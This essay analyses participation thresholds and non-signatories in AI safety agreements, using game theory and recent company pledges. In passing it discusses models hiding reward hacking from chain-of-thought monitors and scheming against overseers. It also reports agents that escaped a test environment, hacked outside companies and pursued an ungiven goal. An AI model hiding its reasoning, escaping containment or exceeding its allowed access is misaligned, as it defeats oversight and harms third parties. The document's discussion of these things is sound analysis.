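# Minimum participation thresholds and non-signatory developers in AI safety agreements

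## Why an agreement must say who has to join

In an AI safety agreement, AI companies, or the governments that oversee them, promise to take steps that lower the risk from AI models. Some steps take little money or effort, and companies take them regardless of what others do. Other steps require a company to give up money, time or performance, so it matters a great deal to the company whether its competitors do the same. Drafters of pollution and arms treaties faced this problem long ago, and they commonly deal with it by specifying how many members, or which ones, must join before the treaty binds anyone.

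The companies in question are mostly frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. There are few of them, though drafters can reasonably disagree about what counts as "near".

### A safety practice with a price

A costly safety practice is a step that lowers the risk from a model but requires its developer to spend money or time or to give up some performance. One example is not rewarding a model's written reasoning. Leading models now write working notes in ordinary language, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. During training, the developer gives the model many tasks and rewards success, which makes whatever led to the success more likely. Developers can also reward the notes themselves, for example for being short or containing nothing offensive, but a developer that follows this practice rewards only the answer.

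The notes are useful to overseers because the model has had little reason to make them look good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that models that exploit a flaw in their training often write something like "Let's hack" first. If the developer penalises sentences like that one, training favours any change that avoids the penalty. The model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating and stop writing about it, and a developer who sees only clean notes cannot tell which has happened. The worst case is scheming, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides them from the people overseeing it.

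Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote only that such rewards "might" make the notes less faithful, and they asked for more research. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported on 13 evaluations in which a monitor tried to work out what a model was doing. In almost every setting, monitors did better when they read the notes than when they saw only actions and answers. Two of OpenAI's large training runs also did not noticeably degrade the notes. So the notes seem worth protecting, and ordinary training seemed to leave them readable as of December 2025, though two runs are weak evidence about much larger ones.

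A developer that leaves the notes alone may give up some safety. Korbak and colleagues thought it plausible that rewarding good reasoning could make models reason more safely, and could help with tasks whose answers are hard to check. A developer that shows the notes to users also has legal and reputational reasons to want them to look harmless. Leaving the notes alone might also require more computing, and the nearest thing to a measurement of this is what OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax". A developer can replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model's notes are easier to monitor, but it needs more computing to reach similar capability. Because this is a related but different choice, it illustrates the kind of burden involved but gives little indication of its size.

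Keeping to the practice also takes work. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how Anthropic broke it several times by accident. As a mitigating factor, Redwood noted that Anthropic was not relying much on readable reasoning in its own safety case. Redwood credited OpenAI with apparently avoiding the mistake, reportedly through a lot of continuing staff effort.

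### Why each company waits for the others

The developer pays these costs, while much of the benefit goes to other people. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A practice that prevents such an accident also protects other companies, including those that have not adopted it. A company that benefits from this lower risk without sharing the costs is free-riding.

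Two hypothetical companies, A and B, illustrate the result. A company that forgoes the rewards loses 3 units but lowers the danger for both, which is worth 2 units to each. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's.

| Invented example | B forgoes the rewards | B uses the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **A forgoes the rewards** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A uses the rewards** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both forgo, each gains 2 + 2 and loses 3, for a net gain of 1. If only A forgoes, A gains 2 and loses 3, for a net loss of 1, while B gains 2 and loses nothing.

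If B forgoes the rewards, A gets 2 by using them and 1 by forgoing them. If B uses them, A gets 0 by using them too and −1 by forgoing them. A is therefore better off by 1 using the rewards, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both companies use the rewards and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had forgone them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If one company's restraint is worth *b* to each of the two companies and costs the company that adopts it *c*, the dilemma exists when *c* is between *b* and 2*b*. If *c* is below *b*, each company gains by restraining itself, whatever the other does, and they don't need an agreement. If *c* is above 2*b*, restraint is not worth its cost even when both companies adopt it.

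People in the industry describe their own position in similar terms. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that a company that slows alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want rules that apply to every company at the same time.

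All of that is about slowing research as a whole, which would be a much bigger sacrifice than leaving some notes unrewarded. It is less certain that the smaller practice creates a dilemma. OpenAI seems to be following it without an agreement, which suggests that *c* is currently below *b* for OpenAI. thezvi similarly argues that labs would serve their own interests by moving more of their resources into safety work in general, but underinvest anyway. If that is right, some of what looks like a dilemma is bad judgement, which a threshold will not correct. If rewarding the notes began to give a clear lead in performance, *c* would rise for every company that held back, and the table would start to describe their situation.

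### Promises that depend on other promises

If A promises unconditionally to forgo the rewards, B compares 1 with 2 and keeps using them. A has made itself worse off without changing B's behaviour.

Suppose instead that A promises to forgo the rewards if B does, and to use them otherwise, and that B believes this. B then gets 1 if both companies forgo the rewards and 0 if both use them. B can no longer get 2 by using the rewards while A forgoes them, so it does better by joining. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) states the general result that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional one is not.

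*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) attributes part of the Paris Agreement's weak results to national pledges that hardly ever depended on what other countries did, so large polluters kept free-riding. Its proposed remedy is inspired by the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states agree to give their presidential electors to the winner of the nationwide vote once the member states hold a majority of all electors.

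B has to believe A's promise, and each has to be able to check on the other. This is difficult when the practice happens inside a company's own training runs, where even the company can get it wrong by accident.

In an agreement among more than two companies, each commits only if enough others do, so the drafters have to specify what counts as enough. The participation threshold defines who must join before the agreement's obligations bind anyone. Entry into force is the moment those obligations start to bind, so a company may sign months earlier and owe nothing until then. A pivotal signatory is one whose withdrawal would drop the group below the threshold.

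A company has more reason to stay in an agreement when it is pivotal. Suppose an invented company C has the same costs and benefits as A and B, the threshold is two, and the obligations lapse if membership falls below it. A and B sign and get 1 each. Both are pivotal, since the agreement would end if either left and both would return to 0, so they stay. C gets 4 without signing. If it joined, its benefits would rise to 6 but it would bear costs of 3, leaving it with 3, so it stays out. If the threshold is three instead, C gets 3 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. However, any one of the three can then stop the whole agreement by refusing to sign.

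### Pledges, treaties and laws

Drafters can write a minimum participation threshold into a pledge by companies, a treaty between states or a law. The three differ in how they treat a non-signatory, a developer that has not signed.

A pledge binds only the companies that make it, and sometimes only through their reputations. Sixteen companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but the text had no legal weight and did not apply to competitors that had not agreed to it (Sloan, 2024, *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*). The White House accord of September 2026, which has six US signatories, is also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

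A treaty binds the states that consent to it. Each member state passes or applies its own laws to make the companies on its territory comply, whether or not they wanted the treaty. States that stay out have no obligations under it, and neither do their companies. No world authority enforces the treaty. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) therefore assumes, like other work on environmental treaties, that an agreement must be "self-enforcing", meaning that states must find it attractive both to sign and to carry out.

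A law binds every company in a market, including the ones that lobbied against it. US export controls applied to Anthropic without its signature, and in mid-2026 it suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply, as Nolan recounts.

A law can bind a company that refuses to sign anything, but only within the lawmaker's jurisdiction. A treaty can bind unwilling companies only through the laws of its member states. A pledge cannot bind them at all, and its signatories can at most make staying out less attractive.

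A drafter must therefore decide who has to join before the obligations start, and what happens to those who do not. These decisions affect each other, because a low threshold leaves more outsiders to deal with and a high one gives each holdout more power. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose comment on the July statement thezvi quotes, thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and that other countries would obviously follow their lead. If other countries did not follow, the drafter would still have to decide how the agreement treats them.

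### The developers in December 2026

The short, incomplete list below names companies that would have to join. It separates developers that keep their models on their own servers from those that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the information on releases comes from Lambert's October 2026 Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*.

| Developer | Country | Main models | Open weights |
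|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | No |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Only gpt-oss, a separate line from its flagships |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Only Gemma, a separate line from its flagships |
| Meta | United States | Muse, Llama | Yes, for some models, with conditions on use |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Yes |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron | Yes, with much of the training data |
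| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Yes |
| Zhipu | China | GLM | Yes |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax | Yes |
| Mistral | France | Mistral | Yes, for some models |

Elon Musk's xAI, which signed the White House accord, also belongs on any such list. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names SpaceX instead of xAI.

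The highest-ranked models are American and closed. In the October 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google came next. The best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, describes it as the largest open model in the world by number of parameters.

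Leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the capability lag, which is the time by which one developer's best model trails the best model available. It does this by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The true lag could be longer, because companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

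Such figures also depend on which tests are used. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. If an agreement had defined "frontier" developers as those within ten points of the leader, this change would have removed every open-weight developer from the group.

There are few AI developers outside the two big countries. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, raised Mistral as a possible answer to Europe's worries about depending on foreign AI. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the training data.

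The Chinese companies' open models are well ahead of the American ones in use, as opposed to test scores. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026) cites figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face showing that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, against 418 million downloads for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Three large Chinese companies from other parts of the technology industry have also begun building language models from scratch. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likens them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

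## What existing company pledges ask of signatories and outsiders

Nine of the twelve developers in the table above have signed the Seoul commitments, and five have signed the White House accord. xAI has signed both. A drafter looking for precedents will want to know who joined each pledge, when its obligations began, and how it affects developers that did not sign.

Neither pledge has a participation threshold. Some companies have made their promises depend on what competitors do, but in their own safety policies, and mostly to keep the option of dropping those promises.

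### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, lists nine American signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

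Each signatory promised to decide what level of severe risk from a model would be intolerable, to check its models against that level, and to explain how it would keep them below it. It also promised to publish all this as a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The most demanding promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep its risks below that level.

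*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets no minimum number of signatories and no date of entry into force, and it does not require any particular company to sign before the others are bound. The word "threshold" appears many times in the text, but it always refers to how dangerous a model is, never to how many companies have joined. Each company's promises began when it agreed to them, so the pledge would have started with a single signatory. The text does not mention non-signatories. Signatories may deal with them as before, and no promise lapses because a competitor stayed out. New companies could join later, and the UK government last added names to its official page, which has the same title, on 7 February 2025, a few days before the French summit.

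On paper, sixteen companies promised to halt development in some circumstances whatever their competitors did. In the two-company example, an unconditional promise like this left company A worse off and did not change B's behaviour. Why would so many companies make one?

Part of the answer is probably that each signatory controls what its promise means. It sets its own risk thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", and may later change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The commitments also cover only frontier models, defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this definition exempts a signatory's best model if it trails the leader by six months. The drafters almost certainly did not mean this, but a company that wanted to avoid the obligation could argue it.

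METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks which signatories have published a framework. Its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers twenty companies. Four of them (Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax) were not among the original sixteen signatories, so they joined later.

| | Published a safety framework | Published something narrower | Published none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First sixteen** | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
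| **Joined later** | Magic, Nvidia | | 01.AI, MiniMax |

That is twelve out of twenty. METR had already counted twelve in March 2025, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and it still counted twelve in its update of 9 December 2025. There was no penalty for missing the deadline, and the total did not change in the nine months after it had passed.

All three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) are in the last column, as is Mistral, the only signatory from the European Union. The companies with the highest-ranked models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all published frameworks, so the missing ones are less dangerous than they would seem from the count alone. But it is hard to credit the Seoul summit for the leaders' frameworks, because all three companies had published a first version before it, Anthropic in September 2023.

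Publishing a document is also the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep, and some companies promise little in theirs. In its framework, Meta commits to protecting its models against theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta could therefore drop a protection because it cost too much, even though a promise matters most when a protection is costly.

There was already reason to doubt voluntary commitments before the Seoul summit. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four large developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the government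 replied that the new ones were "a historic first". This doesn't answer the question, but the claim has some merit. There were no company frameworks before September 2023 and twelve by March 2025, and outsiders can compare them with what the companies do.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is shorter and newer, and its terms are more specific. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI.

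Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls on what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These include making sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which had recently happened at three of the six companies.
- An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
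- An external auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls independently.
- A committee of independent board members who oversee the work and receive the reports.

Trump called the voluntary AI accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no timeline (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The Jerusalem Post reported that Trump's AI task force later set a deadline for the external auditor.

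This accord also has no participation threshold. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed, and the other six went ahead without them. If the accord had required every large American developer to sign, either company could have blocked it. Both had already signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, so they had not rejected safety pledges in general. It is unclear why they did not sign this one.

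Amazon's absence matters because it makes Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Mistral and all Chinese developers are also absent, though a group of Chinese companies made separate commitments in December 2024. Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted the text after a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Hiscott and Hendrycks still counted six signatories on 13 October, and no company seems to have announced since then that it is joining.

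The accord recommends its four layers to all frontier developers, but only the six signatories have committed to them. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to the opposite of a participation threshold, since each company is responsible for itself regardless of who else has joined.

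Companies may have one small incentive to join. Representatives of the participating companies are to meet regularly to write safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will eventually turn the measures into law. A company that expects this might want to take part in those meetings. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon have not joined so far.

The lack of a threshold would do little harm if the accord covered only practices the signatories would follow anyway. Deutscher observes that the six had already adopted several of the practices. For those, the cost *c* is below the benefit *b*, so there is no dilemma to solve. The external auditor and the board committee are more likely to be new burdens, at least for some of the six.

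Critics think this does not address the main problem. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, wants legal liability and regulation because developers are racing and the public bears the consequences of their unsafe decisions.

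Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a different account after the meeting, saying there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he is right, companies will adopt good safety practices out of self-interest, and a drafter need not worry about thresholds or penalties. Pascal's view implies that the accord will hold only until a practice becomes expensive. Recent events favour Pascal's view. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security for months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. Self-interest did not prevent that incident, but it is only one case at one company, and bad management could explain it as well as competition could.

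Zuckerberg answered the complaint that the accord is thin by saying it is only a start. An accord that its signatories can later extend has some value. But a company can sign an undemanding pledge and then refuse a stricter version, and nothing in this accord makes refusing awkward.

### Clauses that refer to competitors

Once the Seoul commitments had sent companies off to write their own frameworks, several of them added the conditions that the shared text lacked.

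The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the most open about depending on other developers. It presents its protections as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and says that Google's own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower condition. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

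From late 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a footnote along similar lines. Version 3.0, of February 2026, went further by separating the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. Anthropic would still delay development alone if it judged both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

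Most of these clauses work in the opposite direction from the conditional promises that can overcome a prisoner's dilemma, though they look similar. A participation threshold binds a company only once enough others join, whereas under the Google and OpenAI clauses the company starts out with protections and may drop some of them if others do not follow.

The vagueness matters as well, and the invented example of companies A and B shows how much. Let *p* be the chance that A forgoes the rewards if B does, and *q* the chance that A forgoes them even if B does not. B does not know what A will do, so it compares its average results:

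- If B forgoes the rewards, it gets 1 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, which averages 2*p* − 1.
- If B uses the rewards, it gets 2 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, which averages 2*q*.

B does better by forgoing the rewards only if 2*p* − 1 is greater than 2*q*. This means *p* − *q* must be greater than ½, so B's choice has to raise the chance of A's restraint by more than 50 percentage points. If A makes a firm conditional promise, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so B forgoes the rewards. If A's promise is unconditional, *p* = *q* = 1, so B's choice doesn't affect A's and B uses the rewards. If B thinks A would probably hold back anyway, say with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, the difference is only 0.3 and B still uses them.

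Google says its protections "may depend" on whether other organisations adopt similar protocols. It has not disclosed how many organisations must do so, which ones, or who decides whether their protocols are similar, so competitors learn little from the statement.

OpenAI's clause is easier to predict, but a single careless developer is enough to trigger it. The clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than that developer, so OpenAI can't drop to the same level. But if every company had this clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, provided each company judged that doing so didn't add to the risk.

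Anthropic's version 3.0 has the most interesting condition for a drafter because it depends on Anthropic's position in the race rather than on anyone else's promise. A company with a clear lead can wait for a while without losing first place, so it can start without a coalition. It no longer has a reason to wait once the lead is gone. However, Anthropic judges for itself whether it is in the lead, and it can rewrite the condition. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions after 3.0, two of them from April 2026.

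A policy with such a clause may not fulfil the Seoul commitments. Companies can change their approach under the commitments if they explain why, but the promise to halt has no exception for careless competitors.

The companies have a reasonable defence for some risks. For misuse such as getting an AI model's help with a biological weapon, Google is right that protections lose much of their value unless nearly everyone has them. If one capable model without safeguards is already available, a criminal will use that model, and another developer's safeguards will prevent very little.

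The defence is much weaker for accidents that a company's own models cause. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, better controls at OpenAI would have prevented harm whatever other developers were doing. Similarly, a developer that does not base rewards on its models' reasoning notes makes those models easier to oversee, whatever others do. A clause that lets a company relax because others have should therefore cover only misuse, or at least treat misuse and accidents separately. OpenAI's clause comes closest to this, since it applies to one area of capability at a time.

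### Amodei's three steps as three thresholds

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 did so as individuals, so the statement did not bind any company. But it helped make "pacing" the usual word for slowing AI development without stopping it.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan under the same name. It gave two reasons for urgency: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in the Hugging Face attack a large group of AI agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. Amodei worried that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

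Each of the plan's three steps needs a larger group than the one before. Amodei does not call these group sizes thresholds, but a drafter can read them that way.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get access like an employee's and check that a company keeps its safety commitments | One company is enough to begin |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress | Frontier companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments |
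| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, with checks on compliance | The United States, other democracies and, above all, China |

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and unconditionally, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. This is a sensible place to start because someone inside a company with an employee's access is well placed to see whether it keeps its promises. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The White House accord's external auditor is a related idea, but the accord does not specify that kind of access.

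A participation threshold would be most useful for democratic coordination, but Amodei's plan does not specify how many companies would have to join or which ones. For example, it is unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be enough, or whether Amazon or Mistral would also have to join. Amodei does say that some forms of coordination are legally difficult, mainly because of antitrust law, and would need government support.

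This group may also be too small for what Amodei wants from it. He hopes that slowing down could allow "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and believes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. But Moonshot trails by only 93 days, on Raschka's measure. If the democratic companies took an extra 365 days to reach some dangerous level of capability and Moonshot kept to its old schedule, Moonshot would get there 365 − 93 = 272 days before them.

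This rough calculation probably overstates the problem. Companies that are behind learn from the leaders' models and published research, so they would slow down somewhat if the leaders did. The true lag may also be longer than the public scores indicate, and American export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to keep, could lengthen it. Still, with a gap of about three months, the democratic companies could pause for weeks or a few months, but a year-long pause looks very hard without China.

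Global coordination would solve this, but it is the step Amodei is least confident about. He says democratic governments should attempt it "to the extent this is possible". The steps also need not happen strictly in order, so none of them triggers another. Anthropic has not, for example, promised to slow down by a certain amount once OpenAI and Google agree to do so. As far as the public documents show, no frontier developer has made a conditional commitment of that kind.

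By November, Amodei was placing more weight on law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Such a law would cover Microsoft and Amazon, but not Moonshot's and DeepSeek's work in China.

### One company waits six weeks

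The second essay also reported that Anthropic had acted on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to work on security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and said it would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

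This is about as close as any real case has come to company A forgoing the rewards while company B uses them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days.

Six weeks is 42 days, so on this estimate about 5 to 7 percent of the delay becomes extra time for the world. Two things plausibly account for most of the loss. Other developers did not stop, and the world reaches dangerous capabilities when any one developer does. Anthropic's own research also continued, so it may recover part of the lost time once pretraining starts. A joint delay by every frontier developer would have removed the first loss but not the second. The figure comes from a model, and a small change in its assumptions about how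 quickly competitors follow could change it considerably. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about ten for a six-week delay by one company to give the world even an extra month.

Amodei defends acting alone on grounds that do not depend on the days gained. He says Anthropic's voluntary measures demonstrate its belief in the principles it wants in law, and he argues that such measures spread through a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

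If this is right, adopting a safety practice also earns a company a reputation that helps it recruit and sell, a gain *r* that the earlier table leaves out. The company then adopts the practice on its own whenever *c* − *r* is less than *b*, so some practices that looked like dilemmas no longer are. In the invented example, *c* is 3 and *b* is 2, so any *r* above 1 would be enough.

The evidence for the theory is mostly Amodei's account of Anthropic's recruiting, and Anthropic benefits if people believe it. The White House accord is consistent with the theory, since it followed the first essay within weeks and included a call for outside auditors. But Zuckerberg drafted it after the Hugging Face attack had put every developer under pressure, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed. The theory is also most believable for practices like admitting evaluators, which job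 applicants can admire and a company can adopt without falling behind its competitors. Amodei concedes that commercial competition works against this effect, and that leading the field makes Anthropic's example more powerful but also speeds up everyone else.

Six weeks of delay may well have been worth it as a signal. A long delay is harder to justify because the company gives up its lead. A delay long enough to change when dangerous models arrive would be worth it as a signal only if the reputational gain grew along with what the company gives up, and there is little reason to expect that it would.

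## Working out how many developers are enough

Anthropic's delay did little on its own to postpone dangerous models. An agreement becomes worth joining at some number of companies between one and all of them. Economists who study environmental treaties have been trying to find that number since the early 1990s, and their simplest model is a reasonable place to start.

### Ten invented developers

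Suppose that *n* developers could adopt a safety practice and that *k* of them do. Each adopter lowers risk by an amount worth *b* to every developer, including itself. The practice costs each adopter *c*, and each adopter also loses business worth *d* to every developer that has not adopted it. So an adopter gets *kb* − *c* − *d*(*n* − *k*), and a non-adopter gets *kb*. If nobody adopts the practice, every developer gets 0.

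This invented example has ten developers, with *b* equal to 1 and *c* equal to 3.5. At first it leaves out competition, so *d* is 0. A developer that adopts alone gets 1 − 3.5 = −2.5. Three adopters get −0.5 each, and four get 0.5 each. The smallest worthwhile coalition, meaning the smallest group whose members each do better with the agreement than with none, therefore has four members.

If each signatory also loses 0.5 to each outsider, four signatories facing six outsiders get 4 − 3.5 − 3 = −2.5 each, so four are no longer enough. Five get −1 each, and six get 6 − 3.5 − 2 = 0.5 each. Competition therefore raises the smallest worthwhile coalition from four to six.

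| Signatories (invented example, *d* = 0.5) | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 27 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 35 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 8 | 44 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

In general, signatories gain when *k* is greater than (*c* + *dn*)/(*b* + *d*). In the invented example, this is 3.5 without competition and 5.67 with it, which round up to four and six signatories. The minimum rises fairly slowly as competition increases, to seven if *d* is 1 and eight if *d* is 2. This helps somewhat, because a drafter would have to guess *b*, *c* and *d*.

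A developer that joins gains *b* from its own restraint, but loses *c* plus any business that goes to developers still outside. In the invented example, joining leaves the first adopter 7 worse off than staying out and the tenth 2.5 worse off, and it is a loss at every point in between. So without a threshold, every developer stays out whatever the others do, and each gets 0 when it could have had 6.5. This is the same dilemma that companies A and B faced, but with ten developers instead of two.

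The model counts the business that signatories lose to outsiders but not what outsiders gain from it. If each outsider gained the 0.5 that each signatory lost to it, an outsider facing six signatories would get 9 instead of 6. Staying out would be more tempting, but the smallest worthwhile coalition would still be six, because that minimum depends only on whether signatories get more than 0.

### What holds six signatories together

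Suppose the agreement has a participation threshold of six, its obligations lapse if membership drops below that, and six developers sign. If any one of them left, the agreement would end and that developer would get 0 instead of 0.5, so all six are pivotal and stay. A seventh developer would get 2 by joining but gets 6 by staying out, so it stays out. The agreement in this invented example is stable, but four companies free-ride on it, and each gets twelve times the payoff of a signatory.

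Every developer would rather be one of the four that stay out. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) compares this to the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. If the players choose one after another, the first to choose stay out and leave the last ones to sign. In *Not It*, McEvoy found similar behavior in an experiment on coalitions that did not need everyone. Participants hurried to opt out when free-riding paid more. An AI developer that announces early and loudly that it will never sign may be doing the same thing, so a drafter should not take every such announcement at face value.

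This analysis assumes that everyone can see who has left. Barrett makes the same assumption about what countries do, but it is much less safe for training runs inside a company. A threshold can discourage open withdrawal, but it gives a company no reason to keep a promise that nobody can check. If one of the six hypothetical signatories secretly abandons the practice, the lapse clause isn't triggered, because nobody knows that only five still comply. The cheater then gets 5 instead of 0.5, and the other five get −1 each.

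### The veto

A threshold of six is stable, but a higher one would turn more free-riders into contributors. Under a ten-of-ten rule, nobody free-rides, and the hypothetical developers get a total of 65 instead of 27. Each developer is pivotal, so one that refuses to sign gives up 6.5.

Any one of these developers can stop the agreement. It might hold out for better terms, or refuse for a reason unrelated to the model, such as a new chief executive or advice from its lawyers. Suppose each invented developer has a 10 percent chance of refusing for such unrelated reasons, independently of the others. Suppose also that the willing ones still free-ride when they can, so only as many sign as the threshold requires.

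| Threshold (invented example) | Chance that enough are willing | Total gain if they are | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 99.8% | 27 | 27 |
| 7 of 10 | 98.7% | 35 | 35 |
| 8 of 10 | 93.0% | 44 | 41 |
| 9 of 10 | 73.6% | 54 | 40 |
| 10 of 10 | 34.9% | 65 | 23 |

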